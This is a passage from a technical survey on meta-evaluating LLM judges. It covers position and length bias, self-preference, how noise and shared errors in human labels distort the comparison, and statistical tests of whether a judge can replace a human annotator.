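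The five best judges agreed with each other (κ = 0.46) more than with people (κ = 0.28). In 9% of the comparisons, all five gave a verdict that the annotator had rejected. Each pair had only one annotator, so some of these cases may be the annotator's mistakes.

Asking a judge for an explanation doesn't solve this problem. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people only the judges' explanations, without the question or responses, and asked which response each one favoured. When a judge had disagreed with the human label, readers inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human one from 2%. So an explanation can coherently support a verdict that people reject. Requesting explanations also did not reliably improve the verdicts, and made them slightly worse on average when judges assessed each criterion in a separate call.

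### Order of the answers

Position bias is the easiest bias to isolate, because swapping two answers changes nothing about their content. Norman and colleagues measure it as:

position bias = |share of verdicts won by the first answer − 0.5|

Qwen 3 8B had a position bias of 0.192 on MT-Bench, meaning that one position won 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125. When Norman and colleagues reran both judges on the same inputs, the verdicts were nearly identical, with reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988. Rerunning a judge can't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time it is rerun.

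Harder pairs make most judges less stable. Across the 17 judges in this part of the study, the average share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini it rose from 13% to 38%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 4% to 2%.

These reversals probably explain why GPT-4o-mini scores 50.0% on JudgeBench in Tan and colleagues' test but 67.6% in Norman and colleagues'. If it is right in both orders on 50% of pairs and reverses its verdict on 38%, it scores 50% under Tan and colleagues' rule, which gives no credit for reversals. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders is 50 + 19 = 69%, because it is right in one order of each reversed pair.

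A judge can also change its verdicts often when the two responses are swapped, without favouring either position overall. In PRIMEAPE, Qwen3-32B favoured the two positions about equally, but only 68% of its verdicts stayed the same after a swap. GPT-5 slightly favoured the second response, while most of the weaker judges favoured the first.

A judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. On LLMBar's misleading pairs, GPT-4 with the extra rules gave the same verdict in both orders 91.0% of the time, and its accuracy was 80.8%. When Zeng and colleagues also had it reconcile conflicting verdicts, consistency rose to 96.8%, but accuracy did not improve, at 80.3%.

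### Length and padding

Length bias is harder to isolate because a longer answer usually contains more information. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by padding answers with repetition. They took 23 MT-Bench answers containing numbered lists and added a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 2 cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 21.

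Norman and colleagues instead correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that length bias no longer needs much attention under standard pairwise prompts. They caution that another prompt or task might give a different result.

A correlation near zero is also hard to interpret without the same figure for people. If people tended to prefer the shorter answers on these questions, a judge with no preference for length would rate long ones too highly.

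In PRIMEAPE, judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, and annotators chose it in 60.2% of the same ones. For overall quality, the gap between judges and annotators disappeared when the two lengths were within 25% of each other, and reached 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long. Longer responses differ in content too, so this doesn't prove that length itself swayed the judges. But a judge that shows no bias on answers of similar length may still be biased when one system writes much longer answers than its rivals.

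### Self-preference

A judge that often chooses its own model's answers may be biased, or the answers may be better. Suppose a judge prefers its own model's answers in 70% of comparisons. If people prefer the same answers in 68% and unrelated judges in 69%, quality explains almost all of the preference. If people prefer them in only 55% and unrelated judges in 56%, quality leaves about 14 points unexplained.

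Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with both annotators and unrelated judges in this way, for twelve pairings of a judge and a model from the same family. Nine showed a self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points, the largest being GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked GPT-4's down by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

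Self-preference averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but only 1.7 for safety. A judge may rate its own style as more natural, which would matter less when judging whether an answer is harmful. The many ties on safety also leave less room for self-preference.

Malik and colleagues found a weaker version of the same bias in reward models. They used reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen to rank answers from eight language models to the same 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own model family somewhat higher than the other groups did. All the reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in quality can't explain this.

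A model's own answers can also be harder for it to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored low on the JudgeBench pairs that it wrote, and favouritism can't explain this because both answers in each pair were its own. More likely, it had trouble recognising the errors for the same reasons that it made them.

### Small judges trained for the task

Prompting a large commercial model for every verdict is expensive, so many groups train smaller judges on human preferences or on verdicts by GPT-4. Tan and colleagues tested several of these smaller judges on JudgeBench.

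| Judge | Type | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 56.6% |
| Skywork judge, 8B | Trained to write verdicts | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 40.9% |
| JudgeLM 33B | Trained to write verdicts | 35.7% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Trained to write verdicts | 34.9% |
| PandaLM 7B | Trained to write verdicts | 13.1% |

Training clearly helped the two Skywork models, which are built on the Llama 3.1 8B in the table. The older trained judges did much worse than GPT-4o. The reward model's lead over GPT-4o is partly due to the scoring rule. The order of the responses can't change a reward model's verdict, so random verdicts would score 50% for a reward model but 25% for a prompted judge.

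On RewardBench 2, the best model was also a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It averaged 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.5%. It was better than Gemini at recognising answers that stay on topic (98.4% to 80.5%) but worse in mathematics (77.6% to 89.8%).

Tools can help a small judge answer such questions. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents TIR-Judge, a model trained to use tools while it reasons. With 4 billion parameters, it scored 87.7% on RewardBench, against 86.7% for GPT-4o. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a change of style affects a judge's verdict, TIR-Judge scored 78.0% and GPT-4o scored 72.5%.

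TIR-Judge was trained on reasoning, code and safety data. On RM-Bench it beat GPT-4o in mathematics by 86.3% to 67.5% but was slightly behind in code, and it was also slightly behind on the harder chat questions in RewardBench. It scored about 70% on JudgeBench. The GPT-4o figures used for comparison there match those from Tan and colleagues, so TIR-Judge's lead is only meaningful if it also had to be right with the two answers in both orders.

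A small judge can score well on one benchmark and poorly on another. According to *CompassJudger-2* (2025), RISE-Judge 7B scored 88.2% on RewardBench, slightly above GPT-4o's 86.7%. On JudgerBenchV2, it was right on 70.1% of items, compared with 78.0% for the similarly sized CompassJudger-2. Even the 32-billion-parameter RISE-Judge, which scored 92.7% on RewardBench, scored only 74.0% on JudgerBenchV2. LLMBar reported a more basic failure in 2023, when two reward models trained on ordinary preference data got only 31% and 38% of the misleading pairs right.

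How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness also depends on how the model will be used. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to each question in several standard tests. Average scores on RewardBench 2 predicted the results well (correlation 0.87), but did not predict which reward models were best for training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Tulu model that started with an average score of 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. A reward model built on Llama, which scored 72.9% on RewardBench 2, raised that average to 54.5. One built on Tulu itself, which scored only 49.8% on the benchmark, raised it to 60.2.

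## What noise in the human labels does to the comparison

A meta-evaluation treats the human labels as correct, but people are inconsistent and sometimes wrong, so some of a judge's apparent errors are errors in the labels. Random mistakes by raters make every judge look worse than it is. A bad judge can also look better than a good one if it makes the same mistakes as the raters.

### How random errors lower a correlation

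Suppose a rater's score h is the true quality q plus a random error that has nothing to do with q or with the judge's score m. The error doesn't change how h and m vary together, but it spreads the human scores out. A correlation divides by that spread, so it falls:

r(h, m) = r(q, m) × σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

As before, σ_q is the standard deviation of quality, but σ_e is now that of the rater's error. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that another rater would reproduce, or σ_q²/(σ_q² + σ_e²), so the last factor is the square root of the reliability. Random variation in the judge's scores has the same effect. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the general formula in 1904:

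observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of judge)

Suppose a single rater's reliability is 0.5, and a judge's scores, including any variation between runs, have a correlation of 0.9 with true quality. The rater's noise lowers the observed correlation between judge and rater to 0.9 × √0.5 ≈ 0.64, where a perfect judge would reach 0.71. Two such raters have a correlation of only 0.5 with each other, because both are noisy, so the judge agrees with a rater better than a second rater does. Any judge with a true correlation above 0.71 would do the same, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds.

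Averaging several raters cancels some of the noise. If one rater has reliability R, the average of k raters has:

reliability = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Using five raters instead of one raises the reliability of the human labels from 0.5 to 0.83 and the same judge's observed correlation from 0.64 to 0.82. Two studies can report very different correlations for the same judge just because one used more raters.

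Real ratings roughly follow this pattern. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared three judges on SummEval with a single expert and with the median of three experts. The experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.55 for coherence and 0.40 for relevance. If these values are taken as reliabilities, replacing one expert with the average of three should multiply a judge's correlation by 1.20 for coherence and 1.29 for relevance.

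| Criterion and judge | One expert | Median of three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, G-Eval (GPT-4) | 0.43 | 0.53 | 1.23 |
| Coherence, Mistral Large 2 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 1.17 |
| Coherence, Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.31 | 0.34 | 1.10 |
| Relevance, G-Eval (GPT-4) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 1.26 |
| Relevance, Mistral Large 2 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 1.29 |
| Relevance, Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.34 | 0.39 | 1.15 |

Most of the gains are a little smaller than predicted, perhaps because a median uses less of the information in the ratings than an average does.

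The formula also shows roughly how much of a judge's shortfall comes from the raters' inconsistency. With averages instead of medians, G-Eval's correlation with the experts was 0.57 for coherence and 0.59 for relevance. A perfect judge could reach only about 0.89 and 0.82. Dividing G-Eval's correlations by these ceilings gives 0.64 and 0.72, so the experts' inconsistency explains less than a third of the distance to a perfect score, and the rest is a real difference between G-Eval and the experts.

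In this calculation, "true quality" means the average score that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. If all of them overlook the same kind of flaw, that error is included in the true quality score.

### How shared errors can reverse a ranking

Random noise in the human ratings lowers every judge's correlation with them by the same factor, so with enough data it doesn't change the judges' ranking, but errors that a judge shares with the raters can.

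Suppose a study uses 100 yes-or-no items, and the human gold labels are wrong on 20 of them. Judge A is 95% accurate, and its errors are unrelated to the human errors. Judge B is 85% accurate, and it repeats the human error on 12 of the 20 mislabelled items.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Label right, judge right | 76 | 77 |
| Label right, judge wrong | 4 | 3 |
| Label wrong, judge right | 19 | 8 |
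| Label wrong, judge wrong | 1 | 12 |
| True accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Agreement with the label | 77% | 89% |

Judge B wins by 12 points although it is 10 points less accurate. It gets credit for the 12 items on which it repeats the human mistake, while A loses credit for correcting 19 wrong labels. In general, if g is the share of wrong labels, e the judge's error rate and s the share of items on which both are wrong:

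agreement = 1 − g − e + 2s

If B's errors were also unrelated to the human labelers' errors, s would be 3% and B would agree with the labels 71% of the time. A would then lead by 6 points instead of 10. B overtakes A once it repeats more than 30% of the human errors, twice the 15% expected by chance.

Adding raters makes the majority label more accurate if their errors are random. If five raters are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. But an error that a judge repeats probably has a cause, such as a wrong answer that sounds authoritative, and most of the five raters may make the same error.

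Expert review can also mislead if, for each judge, experts check only the items on which that judge disagrees with the label. A's agreement then rises to 96% and B's to 97%. B still scores higher because nobody checks the 12 items on which it makes the same error as the label. A better method is to review every item on which either judge disagrees with the label and then rescore both. A disagrees with 19 of the 20 wrong labels, so this review would find nearly all of them.

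### Crowd workers and experts

The best-known evidence that ordinary labels can be this bad comes from translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of top systems from WMT's 2020 competition, for English–German and Chinese–English. The translators used MQM and saw whole documents. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the one WMT had obtained from crowd workers, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some embedding-based metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did.

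A metric that agreed with the professionals would therefore have lost credit in a meta-evaluation based on the crowd ratings. WMT's metrics competition switched to expert MQM ratings the same year. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the professionals also followed a different protocol.

A recent study of SummEval compares labels from the two groups on the same summaries and criteria. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used ratings from three experts and five crowd workers, along with scores from 17 open-weight models of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. None of these is a GPT-4-class judge. Some raters are stricter than others, so the researchers estimated each summary's quality with a model from educational testing, which allows for this:

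log(P(score c + 1) / P(score c)) = quality of summary − severity of rater − severity of criterion − threshold for c

They fitted the model separately to the human ratings and to the judges' scores, then correlated the two sets of quality estimates. For the same summaries and the same seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the Spearman correlation was 0.41 with estimates from all eight people and 0.69 with estimates from the experts alone.

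Random noise can't easily explain this gap. The quality estimates from all eight people had a reliability of 0.86, which should lower a correlation by only about 7%, but including the crowd workers lowered it by 41%. The crowd workers seem to have been fairly consistent but to have judged something different from what the experts judged. The 0.86 may be too high, because the model treats one person's four scores for a summary as separate evidence, and a general impression of the summary can influence all four.

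JUDGE-BENCH found that models agreed better with non-experts than with experts, but the two groups had mostly rated different datasets. On SummEval summaries that both groups rated, the larger judges were much closer to the experts.

### A second set of ratings in WMT's 2025 data

Even trained annotators can disagree enough to affect a comparison of metrics. In WMT's 2025 competition, the language pairs annotated with ESA received two independent sets of ratings. Lavie and colleagues based their main results on the first set because the second arrived too late for a full analysis, but they scored the metrics against both in an appendix. The table shows the averages of those scores over the twelve language pairs that have a reference and two sets of ratings.

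| Metric | System level, first set | System level, second set | Segment level, first set | Segment level, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.839 | 0.841 | 0.490 | 0.496 |
| Claude 4 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.339 | 0.346 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.800 | 0.814 | 0.545 | 0.547 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| chrF | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| COMET-22 | 0.697 | 0.703 | 0.550 | 0.552 |

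The six metrics keep the same order within each level. That year's surprising result, that GPT-4.1 was best at ranking systems but trailed chrF on single translations, was therefore not specific to one set of ratings.

Results for single language pairs are less stable. At the system level on English–Japanese, YiSi-1 scored 0.836 to GPT-4.1's 0.761 with the first set of ratings, but 0.734 to its 0.758 with the second. On English–Maasai, which had no reference, GEMBA-v2 fell from first to tenth, and its score dropped from 0.682 to 0.558. A single set of ratings is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing a metric for one language.

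In the segment-level results for English–Maasai, Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 led most metrics under one set of human ratings but not under another. With the first set, Claude 4 scored 0.555 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.543, while most metrics scored 0.489. With the second set, every metric scored 0.673, evidently because the annotators tied about two-thirds of the pairs and no metric could do better than calling every pair a tie.

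The stable averages are evidence only about random errors. Both sets of labels came from people who used the same instructions and interface, so an error common to both sets would leave the rankings just as stable.

### Items on which people disagree

An overall agreement figure mixes easy items with items people disagree on. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for different levels of agreement among the human raters. Their clearest example uses MNLI, a dataset in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with five human labels per item. The researchers used Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge and took the majority of its 20 answers as its label for each item.

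| Items | Share of items | Agreement among people (α) | Judge and human majority (α) | Judge and human majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Over all items, Sonnet's agreement with the human labels is close to the agreement between humans only because Sonnet is compared with the majority of five raters, while the human figure compares single raters. A majority of five is much less noisy than one rater, so a perfect judge should score well above 0.9 against it if the raters' errors are independent.

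Sonnet disagreed with the human label on 11% of the items on which all five people agreed. Many of those disagreements are probably Sonnet's mistakes rather than random error by the raters. Elangovan and colleagues reported the same pattern on SNLI, a similar dataset, where Sonnet disagreed with 20% of the unanimous labels.

The human figures within each group are not a fair standard, though, because the researchers sorted the items by those same labels. Agreement on unanimous items is 1.00 by definition, but a sixth person would not always agree with the first five. A fairer comparison, which can be calculated from the published shares, is to set one person aside and use only the items on which the other four agree. On MNLI, the fifth person agrees with the other four about 92% of the time, and Sonnet about 88%. On SNLI, the figures are 91% and 80%. Sonnet is worse than a person on both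 datasets, but on MNLI the gap is much smaller than it appears in the table.

The study has less data on GPT-4, covering only three pairs of models from MT-Bench and only comparisons with at least three human votes. The voters were unanimous in 51 of these comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 40. Ties counted as a separate verdict, so in some of the other 11, GPT-4 or the voters may have called a tie, which is a milder disagreement than preferring opposite answers.

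Items on which people disagree make an automatic judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues showed why with a simulation that gave each item two artificial human labels and a random label in place of the judge's. If the two human labels on a yes-or-no item differ, agreement between the people is zero, but the random label must match one of them. In a dataset with enough such items, random labels can appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other.

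Sonnet's repeated runs on MNLI had an alpha of 0.96 with each other, and 0.93 on the items that people disagreed about most. Random answers would vary from run to run, so Sonnet's errors are mostly systematic, and averaging more runs would hardly reduce them.

For matters of taste, the researchers propose comparing the full distribution of ratings instead of a single gold label. They group the items by median human rating, then compare all the human ratings in each group with all the judge's ratings. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose the human ratings for items with a median of 4 are 20% threes, 60% fours and 20% fives. A judge that gives each of these items a 4 matches every median, but its divergence is 0.24 because its ratings don't vary as the human ratings do.

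The distributions of ratings can reveal faults that a correlation hides. Mistral Large 2 had the highest correlation with the experts on coherence, but it never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. The divergence combines many items, so a judge can do well on it by giving the right mix of ratings to the wrong texts. When judging GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 on MT-Bench, Sonnet had a better divergence than GPT-4 had as a judge (0.13 against 0.18) but agreed with the human majority less often (50% against 61%).

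### Items with more than one reasonable answer

Even careful raters can disagree when the question allows more than one reasonable answer. A comment may be offensive in one culture and harmless in another, or the instructions may not define "toxic" clearly enough to settle a case. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of making raters choose one answer to such questions. It compares this "forced choice" with a "response set", in which the rater ticks every answer that seems reasonable.

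Suppose 30% of raters would accept only "toxic" as a label for a comment, 20% would accept only "not toxic", and 50% would accept either. If those who accept either choose "toxic" one time in five, 40% of the forced-choice votes are "toxic" and the gold label becomes "not toxic", even though 80% of raters would accept "toxic". The vote would be the same if 40% accepted only "toxic" and 60% accepted only "not toxic", so the vote alone can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

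The researchers write the process as:

forced-choice votes = F × E × θ

θ lists the share of raters who would endorse each response set after careful thought, E describes lapses of attention, and F describes how raters choose when they find several answers reasonable. Averaging more raters reduces the sampling error in the votes, but it doesn't undo F. The model simplifies matters by giving all raters the same error rates and the same habits of choice on a given item.

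Measuring agreement with forced-choice labels can favour the wrong judge because language models may resolve ambiguity differently from people. Suppose 60 of 100 comments are clear-cut and the other 40 could reasonably receive either label. When forced to choose, people call all 40 "not toxic". Judge C labels every clear comment correctly and calls the 40 ambiguous ones toxic. Judge D gets 15 of the clear comments wrong and calls the 40 ambiguous ones "not toxic". D agrees with the forced-choice labels on 85 comments and C on only 60. If either label is accepted for the ambiguous comments, C scores 100 and D scores 85.

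Which judge is better depends on how a moderator wants to treat ambiguous comments. If the policy is to remove any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, C follows it much better. If the policy is to give the writer the benefit of the doubt, D is better despite its 15 errors. With forced-choice labels, the raters' habits determine how ambiguous comments are treated, whereas with response sets the moderator can set the policy openly.

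The published version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tests nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than judges selected with response sets, which shows that the problem isn't confined to invented examples. For yes-or-no questions, Guerdan and colleagues describe the simpler alternative of adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

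### Whether people and judges find the same items hard

If judges did worse on the same items that divide people, researchers could use human disagreement to decide which of a judge's verdicts to check. Cong and colleagues tested this on SummEval with a measure they call residual hardness, which is the average distance between an item's actual ratings and those that their statistical model predicts. If the model predicts 4.2 for the coherence of a summary and three raters give 5, 4 and 2, the hardness is (0.8 + 0.2 + 2.2)/3 = 1.07.

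Across all 17 judges and eight people, the correlation between judges and people was 0.37 for the quality of summaries but only 0.09 for hardness. Restricting the comparison to experts and the larger judges raised the correlation for quality to 0.69, while the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09. The mismatch varied by criterion. An item counted as harder than average if its hardness was above the group's median over all criteria. On consistency, 75% of items were harder than average for the judges, compared with 51% for people. On coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Relative to the other criteria, checking facts against an article was therefore harder for these judges than for people.

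The low correlations for hardness are also subject to noise, because an average distance based on three or eight ratings is imprecise. Cong and colleagues give reliabilities for their quality estimates but not for hardness. Hardness may also mean different things for people and for the judges. Among people it closely tracked disagreement between raters, with correlations of about −0.85 with weighted agreement, but among the judges these correlations ranged from −0.37 to −0.62. When small open models judge news summaries, the result is a reason not to limit extra checking to the items that divide people. We don't know whether it holds for stronger judges.

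### When a biased metric beats a small human study

Noise in human ratings affects human evaluation as well as the evaluation of metrics, so a study that collects few ratings may rank two systems less reliably than a metric would. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia describe human ratings as unbiased but variable, and metrics as biased but stable. Collecting more ratings brings the human average closer to the truth, but scoring more texts with a metric does not remove its bias.

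Suppose system A is truly 2 points better than system B on a 100-point scale, and individual human ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. With n ratings per system, the standard error of the difference between their mean ratings is 25 × √(2/n). Suppose also that a metric scores so many texts that its random error is negligible, but its bias towards one system or the other varies between pairs of systems, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

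| Evaluation | Typical error in the difference | Chance of ranking A first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human ratings per system | 3.5 points | 71% |
| 400 human ratings per system | 1.8 points | 87% |
| Metric | 2.0 points | 84% |

The metric is more likely to be right than the smaller human study, and people overtake it at about 313 ratings per system.

Wei and Jia measured this trade-off on translation data. They first adjusted for noise in the human rankings they checked the metrics against, since a metric loses credit whenever the human ranking of a pair is wrong. After this adjustment, metrics did better than people either when there were few human judgements or when the two systems were close in quality. The second result would make sense if a metric has similar biases for similar systems, since these would largely cancel out in the comparison. A metric that does better than a small human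 study can still give unreliable individual scores, and its bias could be much larger for a system tuned on it than for the systems studied.

Researchers can also combine human ratings with an automatic metric. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang used the metric to reduce the variance of the average human rating without taking on the metric's bias. They proved that no other unbiased method needs fewer ratings, but on summaries and open-ended answers their method reduced costs by only 7–13%.

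Noise in the human ratings is part of the reason. With one rating per text, the share of ratings that the method saves is roughly the square of the observed correlation between metric and rater:

saving = (true correlation)² × reliability of one rating

A saving of 7–13% corresponds to observed correlations of about 0.26 to 0.36. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect metric would save only half the ratings, because the raters' noise remains in the average. Chaganty and colleagues therefore identify two obstacles to larger savings, the quality of the metric and the question raters are asked. A clearer question that raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase the saving from any metric by 60%, and would also make the human ratings more useful on their own.

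## Whether a judge can stand in for a human annotator

A judge's agreement with a gold label is hard to interpret without knowing how often a person would agree with it. When the label is the majority view of several annotators, each of them also sometimes disagrees with it, and how often depends on the task. Researchers can instead treat the judge as one more annotator and check whether it agrees with the others as well as they agree with one another. The comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet with a fifth person on MNLI was a simple version of this. Since 2025, researchers have turned the idea into formal tests that a judge passes or fails.

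### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and some 50 to 100 labelled items. It has five steps:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, measure how well that person matches the remaining annotators, and how well the judge matches them. For categories, the measure is the share of remaining annotators who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, it is the typical distance from their ratings.
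2. Find the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the left-out person does (ρ_judge), and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
3. Run a paired t-test of whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_person − ε. The margin ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, then correct the p-values, because each extra test is another chance of a lucky win. The correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, allows for the overlap between the tests, which reuse the same people's labels.
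5. Count the annotators whom the judge beat. It passes if they make up at least half of the group.

As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers or students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

### A worked example

Suppose annotators A, B and C each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. All three agree on 77 answers, and the judge's verdict differs from theirs on 8 of those. On the other 23, one annotator disagrees with the other two.

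With two labels and three annotators, the judge and the left-out annotator tie whenever the other two disagree, because each matches exactly one of them. The judge does worse than the left-out annotator only when it contradicts all three annotators, and better only when it agrees with the other two against the left-out annotator.

| Left out | Alone on | Judge sides with the other two | ρ_judge | ρ_person | p-value, ε = 0.1 |
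|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.066 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.028 |
| C | 12 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.005 |

Without a correction, the judge would beat B and C at the usual 0.05 threshold and pass. The correction requires the smallest of the three p-values to be below 0.009, the next below 0.018 or the largest below 0.027. Only C's p-value is low enough, so the judge beats one of the three annotators and fails.

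If the annotators are experts and ε is 0.2, the same judge with the same labels beats all three, with every p-value below 0.001. With this wider margin and a much larger sample showing the same pattern of human disagreement, the judge would still beat B and C if it contradicted all three experts on almost 25% of the answers. Calderon and colleagues chose a wide margin for experts because they are expensive, but mistakes may also do the most harm in the work that needs experts. They accept any margin that a researcher can justify, including by the consequences of errors.

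### Which models passed

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models. Two of the models can't process images, so they weren't run on the last two datasets in the table. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Dataset and task | Annotators | ε | Share GPT-4o beat | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX: how two words are related | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 0.50 | 2 of 6 |
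| LGBTeen: emotional support in replies | 4 experts | 0.2 | 0.75 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench: better of two conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing: themes of climate articles | 4 trained | 0.15 | 1.00 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A: sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 0.90 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S: star ratings of the reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 0.90 | 6 of 6 |
| SummEval: quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
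| 10K Prompts: quality of prompts | 13 trained | 0.15 | 0.69 | 2 of 6 |
| Lesion: features of skin images | 6 students | 0.15 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram: describing abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 of 4 |

GPT-4o passed on six of the ten datasets, mostly those with labelling tasks such as sentiment. The main exception is LGBTeen, where experts assessed replies that people and language models wrote to queer teenagers. No model passed on SummEval or MT-Bench, the two standard datasets for judging generated text.

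GPT-4o failed this test on MT-Bench, but it may still be as good as a person there. It matched the majority label on 68% of items, while two annotators agreed on 66%. The dataset has only 120 items with about two annotators each, so leaving one annotator out usually leaves just one other to compare with, and even a good judge can fail with so little data.

Small samples have the same effect elsewhere. When Calderon and colleagues repeatedly drew three annotators and 100 items, the average share of annotators that GPT-4o beat fell from 0.69 to 0.27 on 10K Prompts and from 0.50 to 0.17 on WAX. Nearly every model they examined passed on nearly every dataset when the margin ε was above 0.3, and nearly all of them failed when it was below 0.05.

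The SummEval results also show a weakness in the test. The experts gave 89% of their consistency ratings a 5, and the small open model Mistral 7B gave a 5 to 97% of summaries. Mistral beat all three experts on consistency, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with theirs. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.62, but it gave a 5 only 34% of the time and did not beat any of them. Ties count in the judge's favour, so a judge that always gives the most common rating can pass. The suggested remedy is to give more weight to items with rarer labels.

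Worked examples in the prompt also help, partly by showing a judge how often people use each rating. With four examples, GPT-4o mini gave 84% of summaries a 5 for consistency, up from 31%. In the draws of three annotators and 100 items, it beat 77% of annotators on SummEval as a whole with the examples and none without them.

### Replacing one label at a time

The original test needs the same people to label a large share of the items, which is rare in crowdsourcing. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, which shares several authors with the original, remove this requirement. Their test draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's label and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of such samples:

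α with the judge > α of the people − 0.1 × (1 − α of the people)

The margin therefore allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. On SummEval, the human alpha was 0.60, so a panel that includes a judge needs to stay above about 0.56. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65, while adding GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, so even newer models don't all pass on this old dataset.

The study covers 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for reasoning first, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. The count rises to 95 if each model uses whichever prompt did best, but this figure is somewhat optimistic because the prompt was chosen on the same items. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of 17. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every text model passed on restaurant reviews,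 and none passed on ratings of persuasiveness.

One of the image datasets has known correct labels, so it can be used to check the test itself. The average person labelled 94% of those images correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when a task has clear answers, but it can't show how well the test works on matters of taste.

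### Human-like and unusually consistent judges

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, compare judges with people in a different way. They had 54 models and three trained annotators score 1,994 answers against reference answers, as wrong, partly right or right. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models managed this. The researchers then averaged each model's Cohen's kappa with the three annotators and compared it with the annotators' kappas with each other:

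z = (judge's average κ − average κ between people) / standard deviation of κ between people

A model counts as "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Twenty-three models were human-like and 4 were super-consistent, and these 27 form the study's top tier.

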